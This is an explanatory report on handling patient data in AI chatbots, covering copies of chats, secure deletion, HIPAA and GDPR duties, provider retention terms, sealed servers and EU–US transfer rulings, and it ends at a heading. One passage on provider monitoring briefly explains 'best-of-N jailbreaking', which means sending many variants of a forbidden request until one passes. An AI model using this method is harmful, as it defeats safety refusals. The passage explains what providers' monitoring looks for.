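A chat is harder to classify if the doctor asked the model whether to change a dose and acted on the answer. The doctor should write the decision and the reason for it in the patient's record. The hospital can then delete the chat without losing anything a later doctor would need.

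### Where copies of a conversation survive

Removing a chat from the on-screen list may leave many other copies. Hosted services and local apps store much the same kinds of copies, but in different places.

| Copy | Hosted service | Model on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Chat database | Saved conversations on the provider's servers | A database or chat files in the user's folder |
| Attachments | Uploaded files, sometimes stored apart from the chat | The original file, and a copy or extracted text in the app's folder |
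| Memory | Facts saved from earlier chats | A file whose contents the app adds to later chats |
| Search index and embeddings | An index on the provider's servers | An index on the laptop |
| Temporary caches | The prompt cache and the browser's cache | The operating system's swap and hibernation files |
| Logs | Abuse-monitoring and error logs | App and runtime logs, and the command history |
| Backups | The provider's database backups | The hospital's backup server, and snapshots on the laptop |
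| Synced devices | Phones and computers signed in to the account | Any device that receives the app's folder |
| Fine-tuned model | A custom model at the provider | Weights on every laptop that received the model |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. They let an app find a paragraph about anticoagulants when the doctor searches for "blood thinners". Researchers have recovered text from embeddings, so the hospital should delete them along with the chat. If an app deletes a chat but doesn't update its index, passages from the chat may still appear in search results.

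An app that never saves chats can still leave one on the disk through the operating system's swap and hibernation files. When a laptop runs short of working memory, which a language model makes more likely, the system moves some of the memory's contents to the swap file. When the laptop hibernates, the system writes most of its working memory, including any open chat, to the hibernation file.

A patient's letter is hardest to erase from a model that the hospital has fine-tuned, or trained further, on its old letters. The hospital cannot remove one letter from the changed weights, but it can delete the fine-tuned version and train again without that letter. This is easier if it stored the changes in a small add-on file, called an adapter, because it can then discard the adapter and keep the original model. Whether the law requires deletion and retraining depends on when weights contain personal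 data, which is unsettled.

Half of the authorities that responded in the EDPB's investigation raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for applying erasure requests to backups and waited for new backups to overwrite the old ones, for instance after a month. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, because a damaged backup may fail when needed. But a controller that leaves a backup unchanged has to keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again, as far as possible, if it restores the system. The list can identify deleted chats by number, so that it doesn't store the patients' names again.

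Some controllers anonymise data instead of deleting them. Several authorities found that controllers had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not count as erasure. Removing only the patient's name from a discharge letter would usually not count either.

### Why deleted text can stay on a flash drive

When a user deletes a file, the operating system normally removes its directory entry and marks the space as free. The contents stay until something overwrites them. Many apps store their data in SQLite, a small database engine. When an app deletes a message, SQLite by default marks the message's space inside the database file as free without blanking it out.

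On an old magnetic disk, a program could solve this by writing zeros over the file. Modern laptops and phones use flash memory, which stores data in pages of a few kilobytes, grouped into much larger blocks. The drive can write to a single empty page but can erase only a whole block, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. When a program tries to overwrite a page, the drive therefore writes the new data to an empty page elsewhere and marks the old page as out of date. Overwriting the page three times may produce three pages of zeros and leave the patient's diagnosis in the original page.

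The drive eventually erases blocks that contain old pages, but its controller determines when. Operating systems can use the TRIM command to flag pages that are no longer needed. Ordinary software usually can't read those pages afterwards, but a specialist may still recover them directly from the memory chips until the drive erases the block.

Encryption avoids the problem if the hospital turns it on before anyone writes patient data to the disk. Every page, including the forgotten ones, then contains only encrypted text. The hospital can make all of it unreadable at once through cryptographic erase, which means destroying the key, typically 16 or 32 bytes long.

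Erasing conversations by destroying their encryption key works only if no copy of the key survives. An IT department often keeps a recovery key for each laptop in case someone forgets a password, and it has to destroy that too. A key saved as an ordinary file on the same flash drive could remain there after deletion, so laptops should keep keys in a security chip that can reliably wipe them.

Full-disk encryption normally uses one key for the entire disk, so destroying the key erases every patient's data. That suits a laptop the hospital is about to sell, but not a request to erase one patient's chats. To handle such requests by destroying a key, the app would have to encrypt each patient's chats with a separate key.

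The most widely used guidance on wiping storage comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) define sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. There are three levels, which Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarises:

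- Clear overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which protects against simple recovery attempts.
- Purge uses stronger techniques, such as cryptographic erase or the drive's own block erasure, to defeat a laboratory.
- Destroy makes the medium unusable, for example by shredding or burning it.

A hospital might accept Clear when it moves a laptop from one ward to another. If it sells the laptop, Purge is the better choice because Clear does not erase the drive pages that users cannot access.

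The current edition of NIST's "Guidelines for Media Sanitization", by Chandramouli and Hibbard, replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It leaves most techniques to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, but has a separate section on cryptographic erase, which explains how to wipe encryption keys and when an organisation may rely on keys that somebody else manages. The draft also introduced "logical sanitization" for cloud storage, where a customer cannot access the physical drive.

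The guidance has legal weight under HIPAA because HHS's encryption standard for breach notification refers to NIST publications. GDPR names no technical standard for erasure, but a controller that has destroyed every copy of a strong encryption key has a good argument that it has erased the data, since nobody has reasonable means of reading it.

### One request, handled in two ways

Suppose a Munich clinic with 50 laptops receives a letter on May 3, 2027, from a former patient asking it to delete everything its chatbot has stored about her. The clinic has until June 3 to answer. If the request is complex and the clinic explains this to her by June 3, it has until August 3.

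The clinic's first steps are the same for a hosted service and a local model. It confirms the patient's identity and separates the discharge letter, which it must keep, from the chat, which it no longer needs. Then it has to find the chat. Chatbots usually list conversations by user and date, not by patient, and if the clinic's software replaced her name with a placeholder, a search for the name will find nothing. The clinic therefore needs a record of which placeholder stood for which patient in each chat, and it has to delete her entry in that record at the end.

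With a hosted service, an administrator can look in one place, assuming that the business account allows searches across all its users:

1. The administrator finds the chat and deletes it, along with the attached files and any memory made from it.
2. The clinic asks the provider to confirm that the deletion covers the search index and the sub-processors, and to state when the remaining logs and backups will expire. As a processor, the provider has to help.
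3. The clinic deletes its own leftovers, such as drafts that the doctor downloaded.
4. It tells the patient what it has erased, what it is keeping and why, and when the last backup will expire.

The family doctor received only the finished letter, which the clinic is not erasing, so the clinic has nobody to inform under Article 19. If the clinic had sent a draft to an outside billing firm, it would have to tell that firm about the erasure.

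If the model runs on the laptops, no outside company has a duty to help. The clinic's IT staff have to work out where the app stores text, write a script that searches for it, and run it on every laptop the doctor may have used. If the staff share laptops, that means all 50. With six storage locations on each laptop, there are 300 places to check.

Some laptops will be offline when the clinic sends a deletion command. If each of the 50 laptops independently has a 95% chance of being online on a given day, the chance that all of them are online is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The clinic therefore needs a system that holds the command until each laptop reconnects and records which laptops have confirmed the deletion. It must also repeat the deletion if it later restores a laptop from a backup made before the deletion.

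The clinic could avoid most of this work with a better design. The app could delete each chat automatically a few days after the doctor signs the letter, so little would be left if a request came in May about a letter from January. Or it could encrypt each patient's chats with a key that stays on a clinic server. Destroying that key would make the patient's chats unreadable on all 50 laptops, including one in a drawer, provided no laptop had saved the key. Neither design would remove readable copies in logs or swap files, so the clinic would still have to turn those logs off and encrypt the disks.

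One advantage of local storage is that the clinic can inspect a laptop to see whether the text is gone, whereas it usually has to rely on a provider's assurance that it has deleted the text.

A patient who ran a model at home would have to find and delete the copies alone.

### Who can open the chats

HIPAA's Security Rule lists its technical safeguards in section 164.312 and its controls for devices and storage media in section 164.310(d). The eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* shows which parts are required and which are addressable.

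| Safeguard | Status | On a laptop with a local chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unique user identity | Required | Each doctor has a personal login, and the app keeps each doctor's chats apart |
| Emergency access | Required | Authorised staff can open a chat if its author is unavailable |
| Automatic logoff | Addressable | An unattended laptop ends the session |
| Encryption of stored PHI | Addressable | A thief who takes the laptop cannot read the disk |
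| Audit controls | Required | The system records who opened which chat |
| Disposal | Required | The hospital wipes or destroys the drive before discarding it |
| Re-use of media | Required | The hospital removes the chats before another department gets the laptop |
| Record of movements | Addressable | The hospital knows where each laptop is and who is responsible for it |
| Backup before moving equipment | Addressable | The hospital first copies any PHI that it still needs |

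Section 164.312 also requires the hospital to verify users' identities, guard PHI against improper changes and protect it when it is sent over a network. The network requirement matters less for a local chatbot, unless someone turns on sync or backup.

Article 32 of the GDPR covers the same subject more generally. Controllers and processors must choose security measures that suit the risk, considering cost and the state of the art. The article lists encryption, pseudonymisation, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing, but not automatic logoff or unique logins. A hospital would still struggle to defend a shared password for health data, because it couldn't tell who had read a patient's chat.

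Shared laptops are the most likely weak point. Many chat apps are designed for a computer with one user and save everything in that user's folder. If all the doctors on a ward share one account, each of them can read every chat. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the files only while the laptop is switched off. The hospital should give each doctor a separate operating system account and check that the app doesn't keep its files in a common folder.

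Section 164.312 restricts access by software as well as by people. Some local chat apps run as a small website on the laptop. If such an app doesn't require a login, any program on the laptop may be able to read the saved chats through it. An assistant that can open files needs limits too, because it could otherwise find patient records that the doctor using it has no right to see.

Emergency access conflicts somewhat with secure deletion. A colleague may need a chat while its author is ill, so someone else must be able to unlock it with a spare key. Deleting the chat securely then means destroying every spare key as well. The hospital can keep its spare keys on one well-protected server and record each use.

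Automatic logoff that only locks the screen stops a visitor from reading the chat, but a sleeping laptop may still hold the disk's encryption key in memory, where a skilled thief could look for it. A laptop that leaves the building should therefore shut down or hibernate after a longer pause. Hibernation writes the open chat to the disk, which is safe only if the disk is encrypted.

Most local chat apps were written for private users and may not keep an audit log. Their ordinary logs often record the text of the conversation, which an audit log should leave out. An audit log should show that a certain doctor opened chat 4182 at 14:05, without repeating the diagnosis. It should also go to a server that the doctor can't alter, and somebody has to read it. In 2023, Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State paid $240,000 to settle with HHS after 23 security guards had used their logins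 to look at patient records without a work-related reason. Because the logins were valid, only a check of the guards' activity could have exposed them.

### Lost and stolen devices

The Lifespan settlement of 2020 followed the theft of an employee's MacBook from a car in a public car park in February 2017. Lifespan found that work emails might have been cached in a file on the drive, as Miliard reports in *Unencrypted stolen laptop costs Lifespan more than $1M*. The employee may never have deliberately saved a patient list on the laptop. A chat app that stores its history by default creates the same risk.

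The cached information included names, record numbers and medicines. According to HHS's *Lifespan Pays $1,040,000 to OCR to Settle Unencrypted Stolen Laptop Breach* (2020), Lifespan had decided that encrypting its laptops was reasonable and appropriate but had not encrypted them, so it could hardly argue that encryption was only addressable. HHS also found that Lifespan lacked device and media controls, and monitored it for two years.

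In January 2021, a court took a more lenient view of a similar failure. The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center had lost three unencrypted devices in 2012 and 2013. The first was a faculty member's stolen laptop with information on 29,021 people. A trainee and a visiting researcher then each lost a USB drive, one with data on over 2,000 people and the other on nearly 3,600, according to Mondaq's *Perfection Not Required*. HHS fined the centre $4,348,000.

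Justia's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021) lists four reasons why the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cancelled the fine. Two were that HHS had treated similar organisations differently and had set the penalty too high. HHS had conceded that it could not defend a fine of more than $450,000.

The court's other two reasons concerned the meaning of the rules. According to Hunton's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates MD Anderson HIPAA Penalty*, the court held that the Security Rule requires a mechanism for encrypting data but not "bulletproof" protection, and the centre had such mechanisms, including one for mobile devices. The court also held that losing data to a thief is not a "disclosure", which it took to mean deliberately passing information to someone outside.

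IAPP's *Why this case doesn't mean game over for HIPAA data security enforcement* objects that the rule requires organisations to "implement" a mechanism. The centre began mass encryption of its laptops only in May 2012, after the theft. Francis (2021) argues that "addressable" lets a hospital choose among reasonable safeguards, not adopt any mechanism it likes, and that HIPAA's definition of disclosure covers divulging information in any manner.

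The critics have the better argument on encryption, because a tool doesn't protect anyone if staff don't use it. In any case, the ruling binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so the Ohio hospital can't rely on it. It also doesn't remove the duty to notify patients, and notifying them can cost more than a fine and does more damage to a hospital's reputation.

HHS's proposed Security Rule would largely close the gap by requiring encryption in nearly all cases, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *HIPAA Security Rule Proposed Changes in 2025* (2025) says may go too far. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* lists court decisions that affect enforcement among the reasons for the proposal. The proposal would also require written procedures for tracking, re-using and disposing of devices, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Proposed Changes to the HIPAA Security Rule*.

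Software companies also object that the proposal requires encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) warns that hospitals would have to guess what complies, and asks HHS to name a source. A hospital that encrypts its laptops now with NIST-approved methods would be safe under either version.

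European regulators have also penalized organizations over lost devices. In 2020, Poland's data protection authority fined the Warsaw University of Life Sciences 50,000 zloty after someone stole an employee's private laptop with applicants' data on it. The university did not know the employee kept the data there. A hospital could face the same problem if a doctor installed a free chat app at home and used it to finish discharge letters.

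Thieves can steal saved chats without taking the device. In June 2026, HHS (2026) settled a ransomware investigation with the employee benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays, and attackers often copy the files first. Blocking a chat app from the internet doesn't prevent this if the laptop is otherwise online, because the malicious program can read the saved chats whenever the doctor is logged in. Disk encryption doesn't help then, so the best protection is to have already deleted the chats.

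## What providers promise in contracts, settings and system designs

A hospital that uses a hosted service cannot wipe the provider's disks, so it depends on what the provider has promised to delete and protect, and on whether its own administrators have chosen the settings to which those promises apply. Contracts and help pages are good evidence of a company's commitments, because customers and regulators can hold the company to them, but much weaker evidence of what its servers and staff do.

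### OpenAI's HIPAA guide

OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), posted on March 27, is part of the company's business associate agreement (BAA), so a hospital that ignores it may be breaking its contract. The guide deals with the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, each of which is covered only if the hospital's own agreement names it. The consumer plans and ChatGPT Business are not eligible, so a small practice can pay for a business account and still have no BAA.

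ChatGPT for Healthcare has a separate guide, as do Enterprise and Edu accounts with a "Regulated Workspace", in which OpenAI has switched off features that don't support HIPAA compliance. The HIPAA Journal's *Is ChatGPT HIPAA Compliant?* states that OpenAI will not sign a BAA for Enterprise, but OpenAI's guide contradicts this.

For the API, a customer needs both a signed BAA and what OpenAI calls Modified Retention, which means having one of two settings active. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customers' text out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but features that need stored text can still save it. Zero data retention also keeps text out of those logs and, with exceptions, stops OpenAI from saving it to disk. The setting must be active for the particular organisation and project. If the Ohio hospital's IT staff open a new project and forget the setting, they are not allowed to send patient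 letters through that project.

Under either setting, OpenAI may screen the text automatically and indefinitely keep the resulting metadata, such as the type of alert, its date and a confidence score. The metadata may not contain any of the customer's text or a summary of it.

The hospital also has to check individual ChatGPT features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (January 2026) and *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* (November) differ on some of them.

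| Feature | Ordinary Enterprise and Edu, March 2026 | Regulated Workspace, January 2026 | Regulated Workspace, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Not for PHI | Included | "Improved memory" not covered, shared memory covered |
| Web search | Not for PHI, because outside search companies may receive the query | Included, using OpenAI's own index | Covered, using OpenAI's own index |
| Codex, a coding agent | Not for PHI | Not included | Covered, with conditions |
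| Connected apps | OpenAI recommends switching them off | Included | Covered, but not necessarily the company behind the app |

Improved memory, which draws on a user's past chats, is off by default. An administrator can switch it on, but staff are not allowed to use it with PHI. The January list is now out of date on memory, so a hospital's risk analysis should record the date of the list it relied on.

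The guide leaves the customer a good deal to do:

- control logins through single sign-on, and confirm that each new user may see PHI
- monitor how staff use the service
- back up anything it might need in an emergency
- keep PHI out of support requests, screenshots, user names and workspace names
- delete chats that it no longer needs
- encrypt the devices on which staff use the service, if it needs PHI encrypted at rest

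The app or browser may store unfinished messages on the device, so the hospital still needs to encrypt and secure its laptops when it uses a hosted service. OpenAI keeps Enterprise chats for as long as the contract runs unless a user deletes them or the hospital sets a shorter period. If neither happens under a three-year contract, the first discharge letter would still be stored at the end of the third year.

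Anthropic publishes a similar list for Claude. Its BAA for Enterprise customers covers chat, web search and voice, but not the data that connectors send to other companies. If the customer has applied a HIPAA configuration, the BAA also covers Claude Code and Cowork, two agents that can work with files, in what Anthropic calls "local mode". In this mode, the session runs on the employee's computer, but the model runs on a server, so this is not on-device inference.

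### What the standard agreements say about patients' requests

OpenAI's guide forbids customers from using the service to keep a "designated record set", HIPAA's term for the records that patients have a right to see and correct. This matters because in OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, an older BAA whose version number suggests it dates from November 2024, the two sides agree that OpenAI holds no such records. OpenAI only has to forward access requests it receives from patients, and it has no obligations when a patient asks the hospital instead.

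The hospital therefore cannot rely on an agreement like this to retrieve a chat within the new 15-day limit, which is another reason for doctors to copy any clinical reasoning into the patient's record straight away.

In the addendum, the parties also agree that everything the customer sends is the minimum necessary. That wording protects OpenAI, but it would not help a hospital whose doctor had pasted in a whole chart, because two companies cannot agree between themselves that a federal rule has been met. The addendum caps OpenAI's total liability at three times the customer's fees for the past year or $1 million, whichever is greater. For comparison, Lifespan paid slightly more than $1 million to settle over one stolen laptop.

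A small clinic probably can't negotiate better terms, though a large hospital may be able to. According to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, customers can accept the BAA with a click but cannot change its wording or undo the acceptance from their settings. OpenAI now offers its standard API agreement in much the same way to organisations with an established history of use. It warns them that accepting it does not by itself make their application compliant.

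### Zero data retention in practice

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, which excludes their text from those logs. The setting also overrides any request to store a reply, so an app can't rely on OpenAI's servers to reload earlier turns and has to send the conversation history itself. For the ten-turn discharge letter, this means sending all 24,500 tokens over the network.

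The prompt cache and suspect images are exceptions. There are others:

- Some features still store data with the setting on. Uploaded files, saved conversations and fine-tuning jobs can remain until the customer deletes them.
- If the model passes text to an outside tool, the company behind the tool decides how long to keep it.
- OpenAI can withdraw the setting for particular models and particular customers after written notice. In one variant, meant for severe risks, it may then keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

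HIPAA does not require zero data retention, and a BAA can cover text that the provider stores. Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API, for example, keeps data for 30 days, and a single API organisation cannot combine HIPAA readiness with zero data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*. A hospital can have a BAA with either arrangement, but it ordinarily has to accept 30-day retention to use Anthropic's strongest models.

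Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six such models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N jailbreaking" as an example of what the company looks for. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. The attack is obvious from the whole series, even though each request may look like an isolated oddity.

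Anthropic says that its staff cannot read the retained text by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and they cannot alter the log that records their access. Anthropic also keeps flagged text longer. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives up to two years for the text and seven for the classifiers' scores. A classifier that screens for biological weapons might mistakenly flag a letter about a laboratory infection. The same page gives five years for data attached to feedback, so a doctor who clicks "thumbs down" on a bad draft could cause a patient's diagnosis to be kept much longer.

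A customer with zero data retention can turn on 30-day storage for a single workspace without changing the others. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* notes that the change applies only to later requests. The Ohio hospital could use this to separate its research on public literature, which needs the strongest model, from its letters.

Many regulated customers objected to the 30-day retention period, and both companies have responded with systems that move the stored text instead of deleting it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing. The customer's text stays either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but only the customer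 sees the text that triggered it.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar plan, which the company developed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and their staff review the alerts. Anthropic began introducing the plan in phases in autumn 2026 and meanwhile offers some eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models.

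These systems change who holds the text, which helps if the concern is the provider. But the hospital now has an additional store of prompts in its own cloud account. It has to decide who may open that store, and has to search it when the former patient in Munich asks for erasure.

A customer cannot directly confirm that a provider has kept nothing, though audits help somewhat. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists several security certifications and regular tests by independent firms. An auditor can establish that a deletion process exists and worked when tested, but not that it worked for a particular letter.

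### Four companies' terms compared

The table compares consumer accounts, which a doctor might use without permission, with the business products a hospital could buy. The Google and Microsoft rows are based on terms published in 2025, so a buyer would need to check them again.

| Product | Training on chats | Retention | BAA | Transfer route and location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it | Up to 30 days after deletion, or up to 5 years in training data | No | A private user needs no transfer route |
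| Claude Enterprise | Only with explicit permission | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Yes, for listed features | SCCs. Stored in the US |
| Claude API | Only with explicit permission | 30 days, or none on eligible models | Yes, in eligible configurations | SCCs. Stored in the US, processed there or globally |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Logs up to 30 days, or none if approved | Yes, with Modified Retention | Irish contract company, SCCs. European storage and processing available |
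| Gemini, personal account (2025) | Yes, by default | 18 months by default, up to 3 years after human review | No | A private user needs no transfer route |
| Gemini in Google Workspace (2025) | Only with permission | The administrator decides | Yes | DPF and SCCs. Some editions offer European storage |
| Microsoft Copilot, personal account (2025) | Yes in many countries, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default | No | A private user needs no transfer route |
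| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | No | The organisation decides | Yes | DPF and SCCs. EU Data Boundary |

The last column may be the deciding one for the Munich hospital. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), customers in the EEA and Switzerland contract with OpenAI Ireland. The addendum incorporates the standard contractual clauses (SCCs) wherever OpenAI processes data in a country without recognised adequate protection, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *International Data Transfers via Standard Contractual Clauses*. Anthropic's commercial terms automatically include modules two and three of the SCCs, according to its *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*, so a hospital may have accepted them without noticing.

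Standard contractual clauses would not satisfy the German rule on health data in the cloud, so the hospital needs either to use a company on the Data Privacy Framework list or to have the data processed in Europe.

OpenAI's API offers the second option to eligible customers who have one of its special retention settings, and charges 10% more for it on models released since March 5, 2026. The promise covers customer content but not what OpenAI calls system data, such as account details, usage statistics and support requests, so information about the doctor may leave Europe even if the letter stays there. The promise is also about where the servers are, so the hospital still has to ask about remote access from outside Europe.

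Anthropic's own API has no setting for keeping data in Europe. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two options for processing, the United States only or anywhere, and one for storage, the United States. A hospital that wants to use Claude in Europe can go through Amazon or Google, and Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists European regions for both. The hospital then contracts with the cloud company, and Anthropic's business associate agreement (BAA) does not apply.

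Microsoft 365 Copilot poses a similar risk. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation excluded Anthropic's models in Copilot from the EU Data Boundary, the company's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. If a doctor used one of those models, the letter could go to the United States, even if the doctor had used the same Copilot window for an earlier letter that stayed in Europe.

### The Stanford study of privacy policies

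Private users depend on privacy policies they cannot negotiate. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford examined the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They checked each company's main policy and the related documents that governed its chatbot against a list of questions they based mainly on California's consumer privacy law.

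All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The chats could include health details and uploaded files. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats. The researchers often wrote "appear" because the policies left out essential information about the companies' practices.

Reading privacy policies can show what users have been told, but not which chats went into a model. A company whose policy allows training on health details may filter most of them out without a reader of the policy knowing. The study also looked at American companies mainly through American law, so its findings don't carry over directly to users in Europe, who may see different terms.

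Anthropic was changing its terms when the study appeared. It gave existing users until October 8, 2025, to choose whether to allow training on their data, and extended retention to five years for those who agreed (Anthropic, 2025). Users still have this choice. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the training copies are de-identified, and incognito chats are never used to improve the model. Users who change their minds can stop future use of their data, but Anthropic does not remove it from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress.

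OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for questions about symptoms and test results. The HIPAA Journal reports that OpenAI does not train on what people enter there, but the service does not come with a business associate agreement. Hospitals can use a similarly named product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, with protected health information.

### Servers that the operator should not be able to read

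Apple, Google and Meta have built servers for hybrid assistants that are designed to prevent even company staff from reading users' text. The user's device checks a server's software before sending it anything, a process called remote attestation.

Apple published its design for Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. In simplified form, a request works like this:

1. Each server measures its software when it starts. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. A security chip in the server signs it, together with the server's public encryption key.
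2. The phone obtains these signed statements for a group of servers and compares the measurements with a public log of Apple's software releases. Apple can add to the log, but outsiders could detect a deleted or altered entry.
3. If the measurement is in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it. The machines that route traffic inside the data centre cannot.
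4. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. This makes it hard for an attacker to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.
5. The server decrypts the text in memory, computes the reply and discards both.

The server software has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, so an engineer would have no ordinary tool for reading a letter. When the server restarts, it creates a new disk encryption key, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

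Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own chips inside hardware-protected areas. The user's device checks the software before sending data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found that timing differences at the relay could, under some conditions, help link a request to a user. Google considered the risk low because the system handles many users' traffic at once.

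Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, handles AI features in WhatsApp such as summaries of unread messages. It uses processors that encrypt their working memory, so other software on the same machine cannot read it. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, and sending them to an ordinary AI server would have made them readable to Meta, which the encryption is meant to prevent.

Outsiders can check more of Apple's system than they can with ordinary zero data retention. Apple publishes its server software, along with tools for running it on a Mac, and pays researchers who find serious flaws. Researchers can look for code that stores prompts and test whether a phone refuses a server with unlisted software. But they can't confirm from a Mac that the chips in the data centre are genuine and haven't been tampered with, which still depends on the manufacturer and on physical security.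 For Apple's most capable server model, users also have to trust Nvidia and Google, which supply the chips and the cloud.

### What the law makes of a sealed server

For a hospital, the legal status of a sealed server is clearer under HIPAA than under GDPR.

Under HIPAA, the operator is almost certainly a business associate, as HHS's cloud guidance implies. Its server generates replies, so the operator does more than a courier would, even if the server deletes the data immediately. The Ohio hospital therefore needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with the operator.

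Whether the operator is a processor under GDPR is less settled. After *EDPS v SRB*, an operator that cannot read the letter can argue that the letter is not personal data from its point of view. But its machines perform operations on a named patient's diagnosis for the hospital, and the operator writes the software and decides when to change it. Deloitte, the recipient in that case, had no comparable control over the key.

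The second argument is better, at least while the operator can replace the software. The hospital should want an Article 28 contract either way, because it needs someone to answer for the server.

If the server is outside the EEA, a similar dispute arises over whether the hospital has transferred the letter. The EDPB treats an encrypted backup in a third country as a transfer with an effective safeguard, even when the hosting company has no key. The hospital could argue that it has made the letter available to nobody, because no person abroad can open it, but a sealed server is hard to distinguish from such a backup. The hospital's case is even weaker because the server decrypts the text.

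The design could still matter a great deal in the transfer impact assessment. The EDPB's objection in Use Case 6 was largely that authorities could demand the text or the keys from the cloud company. With a sealed server, the company may have neither. An authority would have to order it to release altered software, and phones would reject that software unless it appeared in the public log, where researchers might notice it. Apple also writes the phone software that performs this check, so the assessment would also need to consider an order covering both, which would be harder to detect.

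These systems now mostly serve features built into phones and messaging apps, which people use under consumer terms. A doctor who asks a phone's assistant to shorten a discharge letter may be sending it to a server that protects the text better than the hospital's approved chatbot does. But HIPAA still forbids sending the letter if the hospital has no BAA with the server's operator.

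## Court rulings on data transfers from the EU to the United States

A clinic can rely on the Data Privacy Framework (DPF) to send chats to a US provider only while the EU decision approving the framework remains in force. The Court of Justice struck down both of the DPF's predecessors, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, and a case about the DPF is now before it. The Court's judgments are the best evidence of what EU law requires of a foreign country, but they are weak evidence of how often US agencies read Europeans' data, because the Court examined what US law allowed rather than individual searches.

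### Schrems I and the meaning of "adequate"

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who later founded noyb, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had decided in 2000 that US companies following the Safe Harbour principles protected data adequately. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which asked the Court of Justice for a ruling.

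In *Schrems I*, the Court of Justice held that a regulator must examine a complaint about a data transfer to a non-EU country even if an adequacy decision covers that country, although only the Court can declare the decision invalid. It also held that "adequate" protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's, because a company could otherwise escape EU law by moving the data abroad.

Safe Harbour failed this test because it bound companies but not the US government. Companies had to set its principles aside whenever these conflicted with US national security or law enforcement requirements, and the Commission had not found that US law limited the authorities' access to the data.

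The Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. It also held that a law giving people no legal means to see, correct or erase their data compromises the essence of their right to judicial protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows governments to limit a right only if they respect its essence, so no security interest could have justified such laws.

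### Schrems II and the survival of contract clauses

Facebook then told the Irish regulator that it relied largely on standard contractual clauses (SCCs), and Schrems rewrote his complaint to challenge transfers made under them. In 2016, the Commission approved Privacy Shield, which added an Ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

In *Schrems II*, the Court found that two US legal instruments did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary or give Europeans rights they could enforce against the US authorities in court. The first, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), let intelligence agencies require American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the programme once a year, but not each target. The second, Executive Order 12333, governs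 collection outside the United States, for example from undersea cables.

The Ombudsperson did not make up for this. The official reported to the Secretary of State, had no particular protection against dismissal and could not issue decisions that bound the intelligence agencies.

The Court nevertheless upheld the SCCs, reasoning that although they cannot bind a foreign government, they contain a mechanism for stopping transfers. If a transfer impact assessment shows that the importer cannot keep its promises, the exporter must suspend the transfer. If the exporter does not, the regulator must stop it.

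The ruling left exporters in a difficult position because Section 702 applied to data sent under SCCs just as it had to data sent under Privacy Shield. A clinic now had to assess US law for its own transfers, even though the Commission had just misjudged that law for the whole EU.

### What the DPF added

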